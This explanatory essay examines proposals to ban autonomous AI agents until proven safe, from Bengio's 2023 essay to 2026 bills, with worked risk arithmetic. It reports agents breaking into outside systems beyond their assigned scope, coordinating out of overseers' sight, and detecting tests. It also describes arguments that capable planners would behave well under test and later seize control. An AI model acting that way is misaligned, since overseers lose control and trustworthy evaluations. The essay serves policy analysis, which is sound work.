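# Banning autonomous AI agents unless they are proven safe: writing, enforcing and agreeing on the rule

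## What the proposal says and where it comes from

A default ban on autonomous AI agents would forbid powerful AI systems that can act in the world on their own until their developers have shown them to be safe. An AI agent here means a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as running code or spending money, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, suggested the policy on 7 May 2023 in the essay *AI Scientists: Safe and Useful AI?*. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. The ban takes up one sentence of the essay, most of which describes the kind of AI that Bengio wanted people to build instead.

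### Scientists and executives

Bengio called that kind of AI a "scientist". It studies data, forms theories to explain them, and answers questions, whereas an "executive" acts in the world. With an AI scientist, people would still choose the questions and decide what to do with the answers. Bengio conceded that such a system could not wash the dishes, but it could help researchers work out how a disease operates or which materials would capture carbon dioxide from the air.

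Bengio proposed using Bayesian inference. Several theories usually fit the same evidence, so the system gives each one a probability based on the data, then averages their answers, weighted by those probabilities. As an invented example, suppose one theory, with a probability of 95%, implies that a new drug is harmless, and a rival theory, with a probability of 5%, implies that it damages the liver in 40% of patients. The averaged risk for a patient is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02, or 2%. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at zero. Nobody can do the full calculation for realistic problems, so Bengio proposed training large neural networks to approximate it. They would be trained only to give accurate probabilities, not to achieve any goal in the world.

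Bengio located the danger in goals. When people give an AI system a goal, it works out subgoals that nobody can list in advance. In his example, an AI told to cure cancer decides to disrupt a molecular pathway that tumours use to evade the immune system. If human reproduction also needs that pathway, the cure is a disaster. Stating the goal in plain language does not help much, because nobody can guarantee that the system will interpret the words as people do. Researchers call the work of getting AI to do what people intend "alignment", and call a system "misaligned" when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend.

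A system that never acts cannot carry out a bad subgoal, so people could have much of the benefit of AI without solving alignment first. Because the remaining danger comes from powerful systems that do act, Bengio suggested banning them "unless proven safe". He recognized that a ban would leave a political problem open. Some people would build the forbidden systems anyway, out of malice or ignorance, especially if the systems gave them a military or economic advantage. He offered international agreements on nuclear power and human cloning as precedents, but wondered whether the present world order could manage the coordination that a ban would require.

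The approach relies heavily on the claim that a system which never acts is safe, but a person or a computer program can act on a harmful answer. Bengio later changed which systems he counted as agents. In the version of the essay now on his website, the safest system only generates theories, and he calls the network that answers questions an "AI Agent", because someone can ask it how to achieve a goal and use the replies to direct actions. The revised essay also has the scientist check other systems. Before another AI acts, the scientist would estimate the probability of major harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a tiny threshold that people had chosen. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) developed the approach further under the name Scientist AI.

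### From the essay to the Senate

Eleven weeks after the essay, Bengio brought the idea to a subcommittee of the US Senate. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, named four factors that governments can influence to make a catastrophe less likely:

- **Access:** who may work with powerful AI, and under what rules. Bengio's comparison was with passenger jets, which very few people may fly.
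- **Misalignment:** how far a system's behaviour departs from what its operators intend.
- **Raw intellectual power:** what a system can understand and plan. This depends on its algorithms, its data and its compute, meaning the amount of calculation that goes into training or running it.
- **Scope of actions:** what a system can affect. An AI in charge of weapons can do far more damage than one in charge of a building's heating.

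He treated these as choke points, since an AI needs some of each before it can do major harm. The ban falls under the second factor, where Bengio spoke of "banning powerful AI systems that are not convincingly safe". This wording leaves out autonomy. He separately proposed limits on what highly capable systems can do through the internet or other tools. He also proposed restricting or banning the development of highly advanced AI by methods that may give rise to unplanned goals, such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards), until there is clear evidence of safety. Bengio told the senators that none of the advanced systems of the day was demonstrably safe against loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI. Read literally, the ban would therefore have covered any of those systems that counted as powerful. Internationally, he called for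 a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In December, Bengio (2023) made the default explicit in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a Senate forum on AI risk. He said that regulators should consider a potentially dangerous system unsafe until the company proves it safe, as they do with a new drug. He now wanted that proof before full training as well as before deployment.

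The trigger also changed between May and December, from the ability to act autonomously to the ability to cause a catastrophe, whether through misuse or loss of control. The December rule would cover an AI that could design a lethal virus but only answered questions, while the May rule would not. People who cite "Bengio's proposal" can therefore mean rather different laws.

### One model, run three ways

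The July testimony warns that it is fairly easy to turn a question-answering system like ChatGPT into one that acts on the internet without human involvement. AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model work through a task by itself, had already shown this.

Non-agentic AI answers questions or makes predictions but takes no actions of its own. A chatbot is non-agentic when it is used only to draft a message, for example. The owner of a bicycle shop might paste in a list of forty unpaid invoices and ask for a polite reminder, then change a line and send it from her own email account.

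A week later she installs an assistant that runs on the same model. The difference is the scaffold, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to use them. The assistant opens her mailbox, compares the invoices with her bank records and drafts forty letters, but she must press a button to send each one. Its permissions, meaning what it is technically able and allowed to access, now include the mailbox and the bank records. Its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving each step, is still low.

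Pressing forty buttons is dull, so she turns the approvals off, adds her payment card, types "get these invoices paid" and goes to bed. By morning the agent has sent the reminders, given one customer a discount, threatened another with a debt collector and paid a court filing fee. She would not have chosen the discount or the threat, but both are subgoals in Bengio's sense, because each is a sensible step towards the goal she typed.

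She changed only the software and settings around the trained model, which took a few minutes. A regulator who examined the model alone could not have told the chatbot from the agent.

Nobody proposes to ban her invoice agent, which lacks the kind of power that worried Bengio. He asked the senators to imagine an AI system with superhuman skill at programming and hacking, an internet connection and a bank account. He thought it would be hard to get strong guarantees that such a system would not copy itself onto other computers, raise money by fraud or pay people to run errands for it.

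### What has changed since 2023

Bengio's essay discussed long-term risks from systems that did not yet exist. As of December 2026, agents are ordinary commercial products. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now solve complex multistep problems on their own, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

Some agents have also broken into computers they had no permission to access. OpenAI disclosed over the summer that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though no human had told them to. *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (Karadeglija, 2026) describes the disclosures that other companies then made. Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations during testing, Google's Gemini hacked three companies in a test of its cybersecurity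 skills, and a Meta model reached the internet by itself and hacked another company.

Bengio's explanation extends his 2023 argument. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks, including some that involve using software tools. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes the resulting system as behaving as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded. Staying in operation and gaining control over its surroundings would help a system achieve almost any goal, so a capable one may come to do both without anyone asking it to. Researchers call these instrumental goals.

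Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses, which seems right. The break-ins confirm that agents will take harmful steps nobody requested, but they are weaker evidence of why. An open letter from scientists in October, which Bengio and Hinton both signed, focuses on a more ordinary failing, that developers had tested the models in environments with weak barriers to the outside. Better containment would fix that, but if Bengio is right about the training, it would do little more than delay the problem.

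Bengio's own demands have grown. In September 2026, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he said that developers should have to convince independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before deploying it, and he called for licences like those in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Two months later, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*, he said the urgent task was to stop the advance towards ever more capable systems that nobody is sure how to control. That goes well beyond the essay, which would have let systems that do not act improve without limit.

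Legislators have begun to write parts of the idea into bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious frontier AI bills in the US Congress. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Pramila Jayapal has published a framework, not yet a bill, under which high-risk systems would have to be shown to be safe in government testing facilities (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). The Stop Rogue AI Act explicitly covers agents, but Common Dreams, a progressive news site, notes that its guidelines would be voluntary.

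None of this is law. No US federal statute yet requires a developer to get approval for a frontier model, and the accord that the heads of the largest AI companies signed with President Trump in September is voluntary. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, so they will soon control the legislature. But Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

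### Bans, pauses and slowdowns

Other proposals sound much like the default ban. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar combines several ideas. It would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). These parts are easiest to tell apart by what would end each prohibition.

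Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a banned system as one that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The ban would last until repealed, and even a developer with excellent evidence of safety would be breaking the law. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a similar bill in the United Kingdom.

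The pause would end for everyone at once, when a new federal agency had its rules and review process running, whether or not anyone had shown a particular system to be safe by then. An earlier draft, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), works the same way, halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards.

A default ban has no end date. It lifts for one system at a time, when the developer produces the required evidence that the system is safe. If no developer can produce that evidence, the ban is in effect permanent, which is why the standard of proof matters.

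The prohibitions also cover different systems. Bengio's rule would permit an AI that far surpasses any human scientist but only answers questions, and he hoped someone would build one. The Sanders and Casar bill, which bans superintelligence, would outlaw it. An agent that is superb at breaking into computer networks but mediocre at everything else would probably be legal under the bill and forbidden under Bengio's rule. Neither measure comes close to banning all AI. Under both, the bicycle shop could keep its chatbot and most likely its invoice agent.

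A slowdown is milder still. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wants the law to slow frontier development and make companies test their models, but regards stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. His outline of November 2026 does include safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models, and a power for government to block models it judges unsafe. The thresholds put the burden of proof on the developer, much as Bengio's rule does, but under the blocking power the government would have to find the danger itself.

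## Choosing the default: forbidden until shown safe, or allowed until shown dangerous

A default ban forbids an agent until its developer finds evidence that it is safe, while default permission allows it until someone else, usually a regulator or an injured party, finds evidence that it is dangerous. With perfect evidence, both defaults would lead to the same decisions. The choice between them matters most when nobody knows whether an agent is safe, which is currently true of nearly every frontier agent.

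At the federal level, the United States allows AI agents by default. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September calls for internal controls on each company's models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee it all, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." When products are allowed by default, an official can normally withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous, but the voluntary accord gives nobody that power.

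### An agent that can pass the test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues for a ban on grounds that better testing would not remove. Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell co-wrote the paper, which concerns agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people do.

Suppose a developer trains such an agent by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as it can, while people control the reward. Because those people may withhold the reward at some point, the agent can get more by ending their control over it than by pleasing them, if it ever has the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general, whose instrumental goals may give them the same reason to resist people.

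The same skill at planning undermines the test. An agent that tries to seize control in a laboratory gets caught and loses whatever it was after, so a good planner behaves well there and waits. Its results look just like those of a safe agent. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, points out that testers cannot find out whether a system would take a chance to escape without giving it one. A real chance may cause the accident that the test was meant to rule out. The agent may recognise a fake one, as OpenAI's Astra model did in about half of its safety tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*.

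Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them. This is stricter than Bengio's 2023 wording, which would let developers build agents they had proven safe. If test results cannot supply that proof, it has to come from another source. That might be a mathematical guarantee or a reliable way to read an agent's aims from inside its network, but nobody can yet provide either for a frontier model.

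The argument assumes that the agent has aims that last beyond the test and can recognise tests well enough to know when to behave. Several of the agents that broke into other organisations' computers this year did so during testing rather than waiting until it ended, so tests still catch some dangerous agents. But if the argument is right, tests would stop catching them as agents got better at planning, and a regulator would see the same clean results whether agents had become safe or were behaving well only during tests.

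### Giving away control

An agent can do harm without deceiving anyone. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, four Hugging Face researchers (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) base their case on ordinary failures, such as errors that pile up over many steps or a stranger hijacking an agent to send out confidential files. They sort systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

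| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | The whole program |
| Router | Which path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How to use a tool, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which tools exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing, unless someone adds limits |

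Mitchell and colleagues then collected product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports about agents. From these they identified fourteen values that people hope agents will serve or fear they will damage, and examined how each is affected as the level of autonomy rises. The results are mixed for some values. For instance, a more autonomous agent can be more helpful and efficient, but it can also put people out of work and leave them with complicated errors to fix. But for safety, security and privacy, they found that the risk grows as people give up more control.

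The paper draws the line below the fifth level. Below it, developers decide what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create vulnerabilities that its developers never thought of. The paper recalls a false alarm in 1980, when US computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews ran to their stations. People found the mistake by comparing the warning systems.

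This argument is convincing about the direction of the risk but doesn't measure its size. Mitchell and colleagues also found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now, when programmers routinely use agents that write and run code. Their definition of full autonomy covers only agents that write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent inside a well-sealed test environment may be permitted, and most of the practical dispute would then be about how well the environment is sealed.

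### What a ban would cost

The most obvious argument against forbidding agents by default is that it could delay the benefits of AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the forecast is even roughly right, a great many people will die for each year of delay, and those deaths are as irreversible as anything a rogue agent might do. Amodei runs a company that sells agents, which is a reason to discount the forecast somewhat, but not to ignore it. A ban on agents would also forfeit only the benefits that depend on autonomous action.

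Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons for rejecting a stop or a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. The first reason would no longer apply if every country stopped together. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks Amodei whether a pause binding all the relevant parties would still be a bad idea. Mowshowitz presumes the answer is yes, which would leave only the other two reasons to justify rejecting a pause. He finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely.

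President Trump's objection is mostly about China. Superville and Tang (2026) report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that when he was asked in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. Even people who take the risks more seriously than he does have some reason to share his worry, because a country that is alone in banning agents loses their benefits and remains exposed to other countries' agents, which can attack its computers from anywhere.

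Smaller countries have a different problem. The British Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, fears that the United Kingdom could lose access to frontier models, most of which come from the United States and China, if it passes a law forcing developers to allow independent testing. He says in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that having rules with "no one to regulate" is as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

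When Amodei called for a slowdown, David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to Trump, said it smacked of "regulatory capture", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On this view, the leading firms want rules that they can afford to follow but newer rivals can't. Compliance costs can indeed favor large firms. If the evidence for one approval cost $20 million, a firm with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up might spend everything it had raised. A default ban would put start-ups at a greater disadvantage than most regulation does, because they would have to pay for the evidence before they could sell anything.

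Some people who want much tougher rules also distrust case-by-case approval. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what dangers a model may pose. They fear companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports.

The standard may also be impossible to meet. As Amodei points out, people can never reduce a risk to exactly zero. A literal reading of "proven safe" would therefore make the ban permanent. Cohen and colleagues would accept that outcome for the most capable planners, but it is a serious defect in a default ban. Legislators who want a permanent prohibition can pass one openly, as Sanders and Casar propose. If they set an unreachable standard instead, they would be offering developers an exemption that no one could obtain.

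Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt the view of AI behind calls for a ban. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because firms and institutions had to change around them. They expect slow adoption to leave time to find and fix failures. They would focus instead on resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, and they warn that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure. This year's break-ins partly support them, since better computer security would have helped against a human attacker too. But agents have gone from experiments like AutoGPT to ordinary products in about three years, which is fast compared with electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a product can be on sale long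 before the economy depends on it.

A ban on agents could also miss much of the danger. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose authors are sceptical of most predictions of an AI catastrophe, argues that software "need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage". A chatbot that cannot act on its own can still give harmful instructions for a person to carry out. Supporters of the ban have no good answer to this unless they add a second rule, about who may use a powerful question-answering system and what it will answer, or adopt Bengio's broader trigger of December 2023.

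### Putting numbers on the choice

Some simple arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. Let p be the probability that an agent is dangerous, B the benefit of allowing it if it is safe, and L the loss from allowing it if it is not. Refusing the agent gains nothing and loses nothing. Allowing it is worth, on average, (1 − p) × B − p × L. That is above zero only when

p < B / (B + L).

| Size of the loss | Allow the agent only if the probability of danger is below |
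|---|---|
| Equal to the benefit | 50% |
| 10 times the benefit | about 9% |
| 100 times the benefit | about 1% |
| 1,000 times the benefit | about 0.1% |

Two people can accept this rule and agree that p is 2%, yet reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about L. Someone who thinks the worst an agent can do is a costly computer break-in may put L at ten times B, and will allow the agent. Someone who has the loss of human control in mind may put L at a thousand times B, and will refuse until the developer has cut p to 0.1%.

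Both inputs are hard to estimate. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, including human extinction, from creating superintelligence. At 10%, approval fails if the loss is more than nine times the benefit, and the loss from extinction would be far greater than that. But the researchers were judging superintelligence in general, so a regulator cannot simply apply their figure to a particular agent. Breakthrough Journal objects to such figures altogether, and wants to see the steps that lead to a catastrophe, and the assumptions behind each one, before trusting a number that looks precise.

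Amodei also objects that p depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain a system, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He is right, and p should therefore not be the same for every developer. But this does not obviously count against a default ban, because a company that must show a low p before it can sell anything has a strong reason to lower it.

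The same arithmetic applies to the case about deceptive planners. Imagine 1,000 agents, of which 50 are dangerous, and suppose that a loss would be 100 times the benefit, so that the limit on p is about 1%. Before any tests, p is 5%, so the regulator should refuse them all. If every safe agent passes the tests and the tests catch 45 of the 50 dangerous ones, 955 agents pass and only five of them are dangerous. For an agent that passes, p is then about 0.5%, so the regulator should approve it. But if all 50 dangerous agents are good enough to pass, p is still 5% after the tests, and the regulator should refuse however good the results look.

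A regulator can also wait, rather than approve an agent now or refuse it for ever. Suppose that waiting would give up a tenth of the benefit and would reveal for certain whether the agent was safe. Approving a safe agent now rather than later then gains only that tenth, so the limit becomes 0.1B / (0.1B + L). If the loss is ten times the benefit, the limit drops from about 9% to about 1%. The main reason to treat irreversible losses differently is that a regulator who waits can still approve a safe agent later, but cannot undo a catastrophe.

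The gain from waiting depends on learning something in the meantime. If Cohen and colleagues are right about capable planners, years of further testing could leave p unchanged, and waiting would amount to refusal. Delay can also lose far more than a tenth of the benefit, since a patient who will die this year would lose all of it.

Refusing an agent at home prevents less harm if a rival abroad will deploy it anyway. Suppose that, if a certain kind of agent is dangerous, there is a 90% chance that somebody abroad will cause the same disaster with it. Refusing it at home then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the highest acceptable chance that the agent is dangerous rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. An agent with a 5% chance of being dangerous would still be refused.

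Bengio and colleagues would not wait for a reliable estimate of p. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people hold back from an action that could cause extreme harm when nobody knows how likely that harm is. They cite its use in geoengineering and in biology, for research that can make pathogens more dangerous. But as L grows towards infinity, the limit on p falls towards zero, and the rule forbids every agent, including one that might have prevented another disaster. Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against AI that somebody else built carelessly. Precaution is a good reason to demand a low p when the loss could be permanent, but regulators need another basis for deciding how low it should be.

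### What people would use instead

The benefit in the formula is how much more the agent offers than the best permitted alternative. If a non-agentic system could deliver 80% of the agent's benefit, a ban would lose only the remaining 20%. For a loss ten times the agent's full benefit, the limit would then fall from about 9% to about 2%. The case for a ban therefore depends partly on whether the Scientist AI, a non-agentic system proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would work.

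The design for Bengio's AI scientist has two parts, a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that answers questions. Bengio's group proposes using the system for research and for checking agents, and hopes it would also help people build still more capable AI safely. In research, it could work out which experiment would best distinguish between two competing theories, and human scientists would run the experiment.

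Much of the plan is meant to keep the system from becoming an agent. Its training objective would not depend on its interactions with the real world, so it would gain no reward by changing anything. Forecasts are a subtler risk, because a trusted system's prediction that a candidate will win an election may itself change votes. A system that learned to exploit this would be acting on the world through its answers. Bengio and colleagues would therefore ask some questions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI does not exist or has no effect on anything else. They also propose using a second copy of the system to block any answer that would influence events in unethical ways.

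Bengio and colleagues expect the design to become safer with more compute, because its training objective has a single best solution and a larger computation should come closer to it. They contrast this with current systems, which some experiments suggest become more prone to deception as developers scale them up. But their argument describes what happens near the best solution. A real network only approximates that solution, and a regulator would need to know how the system behaves where the two differ. The network must also learn to model deceptive agents well enough to predict them. They argue that it can do so without becoming deceptive, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it, but developers would also have to demonstrate this in an actual system.

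Someone could also make the system part of an agent by putting it in a scaffold, as with the model behind the bicycle-shop owner's chatbot. Using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that approves or blocks each action of a powerful agent has a related weakness, because the agent would still be running and people would have to rely on the guardrail to get every important probability right. Bengio and colleagues present this use as a fallback in case society builds such agents despite the risks.

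The 2025 paper is a research plan and reports no working system. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June of that year to develop the approach. Even if the research succeeds, the bicycle-shop owner would still have to send her own invoices, and companies can make a lot of money from software that does such chores.

### Rules that rise with permissions

Most agents are far less dangerous than the ones that worry Cohen and colleagues, so a single default for all of them looks clumsy. The main compromise is to make the rules stricter as an agent gains autonomy and permissions. Mitchell and colleagues support a version of this, since they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Osogami (2025), in *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, argues that regulators should look at the series of actions an agent can take by itself, rather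 than the amount of compute behind it.

After the Hugging Face attack, Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposed in Common Dreams that rules for AI systems should depend on what the systems are permitted to do. An assistant that summarises memos would face light rules. An agent that can log in to live systems, run code or spend money would need tighter controls, such as a sealed environment, limited credentials, human approval for major actions, detailed logs and a reliable way to shut it down. He argues that permissions are easier to observe than intelligence, because an agent either can or cannot reach a protected database.

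Limits on permissions work mainly by reducing L. Suppose the invoice agent saves the bicycle-shop owner $2,000 a year. If she gives it full access to an account holding $60,000, she could lose all of it, and using the agent makes sense only if the chance of disaster is below about 3%. If she gives it a prepaid card with $500 on it instead, that threshold rises to 80%. Both figures leave out harm to her customers, which a regulator would have to count. The model is the same in both cases, but with the prepaid card it is sensible to allow the agent by default, without an official studying it first.

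For ordinary business software, this scheme seems clearly better than a ban. It also avoids having to agree on what counts as superintelligence, which could take legislators and developers years. The scheme is weakest for the most capable agents, because it assumes an agent will stay within the permissions people give it. In the attack that prompted Tsipursky's article, OpenAI's agents recognised that breaking into Hugging Face was outside their assigned scope, and did it anyway. Hundreds of them had shared discoveries and divided up the work on a message board that nobody had authorised.

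A graded scheme therefore has to consider what an agent can do as well as what its operator allows. An agent with modest skills and a payment card capped at $500 can be allowed by default. If an agent is good at breaking into networks, a regulator would have to count every system it could plausibly get into among its permissions, and would often end up with the default Bengio proposed.

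## Defining the systems the rule covers

Bengio's 2023 proposal concerned powerful AI systems that can act in the world. That description explains his concern, but an inspector could not use it to decide which systems to stop. A law could define the systems it covers by what they are, their size, their capabilities, how independently they act or what they are permitted to access. Most published bills use size or capability. This is slightly odd, because the bicycle-shop owner turned her chatbot into an agent by changing only its independence and its permissions.

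### What the system is

A drafter can start with how developers built and trained a system. Cohen and colleagues propose a ban on "long-term planning agents". They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan it expects to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon", a definition the Center for AI Policy quoted in its 2024 interview with Michael Cohen. A regulator would check the training records for what the developer rewarded and over how long a period.

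Cohen would exempt systems that only imitate people. He expects their output to be no better at achieving a goal than a person's, however much calculation they do internally. An agent with a short-term goal would also fall outside the definition. Cohen has designed one that talks to a single person in a sealed room and earns reward only for what happens before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing the world outside.

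Frontier models are hard to classify under this definition. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because developers had trained them to imitate human text and then added some reinforcement learning. He counted them as reinforcement learners, though weak ones. Developers have since rewarded models for completing long tasks with software tools, so the definition might now cover the model behind a chatbot that only summarises memos. It could also miss an agent whose planning comes mostly from its scaffold, if the regulator looks only at the model. Because the definition uses the word "designed", a firm could easily argue that it designed a helpful assistant and that the long-term planning appeared by itself. Cohen accepts that a law of this kind will stop some harmless systems, since nobody can yet define the dangerous ones precisely.

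Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead measure agency from the network's internal activity. They split agency into three traits: how rigidly a system keeps the same preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal after its first attempts fail. For each trait, they would train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and a second probe to find out how to raise or lower that activity. A regulator could then set a maximum level for each trait.

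Researchers have already built similar dials for a chatbot's estimate of its user's age and education, but Boddy and Joseph acknowledge that theirs still needs testing on real agents. If the dial worked, an agent could not pass merely by behaving well during a test. But anyone with a copy of the model's parameters could turn the dial back up.

### How large it is

The usual measure of size is training compute. For a language model, a common estimate is 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. Osogami applies this to Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

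That is above the 10²⁵ threshold in the EU AI Act and below the 10²⁶ in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House bill's July text also sorts developers by revenue and spending, and gives the heaviest duties to the largest. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from Representative Lieu's office, describes a bill that measures compute by its cost.

| Rule | Training threshold | Developer threshold |
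|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | 10²⁶ operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | 10²⁶ operations | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing power | At least $500 million a year in revenue from the systems |

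The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, but some of its other rules can apply to them. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high impact capabilities", and the model's provider takes on extra duties such as technical documentation. The Act also has rules for certain high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications, which apply to both chatbots and agents. Osogami thinks an advanced agent could meet the Act's criteria for systemic risk because of its autonomy, adaptability and role in critical infrastructure. This is only one reading of the Act, and an agent built on a small model could easily avoid the extra duties for large models.

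There is a reasonable case for using size. A regulator can estimate compute before a system exists, which matters if the rule is meant to stop people from building it. Bengio and colleagues argue that more dangerous plans take more compute to work out, so the chance of losing control and the resulting damage should both grow with compute. Cohen and colleagues use resources more cautiously. As Osogami quotes them, a system counts as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources for it "to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The regulator would only have to show that the training was large enough to make the capabilities possible, not that the system has them. Cohen acknowledged that the threshold would be rough, suggesting it might lie anywhere from 10²⁰-something to 10³⁰-something.

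Size is an especially poor way to decide which agents the rule should cover. A size threshold would cover a memo-summarising chatbot if it runs on a frontier model, but miss a smaller model that reasons for a long time before each action. Osogami mainly objects that a threshold on training compute ignores the compute an agent uses while working, which accounts for much of its ability. Counting that compute too would be difficult. One agent may store its reasoning for another to use later, which makes it unclear where a single run begins and ends, and if an agent keeps learning while it works, training is hard to separate from use.

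The developer thresholds also leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act requires high revenue as well as high spending, so a laboratory that raised $3 billion, spent all of it on training and sold nothing would fall outside both tiers. The bill also requires officials to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. Such advances would normally justify a lower compute threshold, but the bill only lets officials raise it. A Senate bill, S. 2938, uses the same figure of 10²⁶, according to CongressDocket, a website that summarises legislation. Under that bill the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the definition would take effect only if Congress approved it. Both bills would therefore make it hard to lower the threshold as less compute is needed to reach a given capability.

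### What it can do

A capability definition targets the danger directly, so its wording matters a great deal. According to the summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, their bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day, and that the company's president said it might be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, the bill might have outlawed a product already on sale.

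By the time the two introduced the bill on 23 September, the test was whether a system exceeds human performance across most tasks, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This is a higher threshold, but a regulator would still need to know whether to compare the system with an average adult or with the best specialist in each field. Casar said the bill would also ban models that try to deceive people, and promised, "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT." These statements are hard to reconcile, because researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests.

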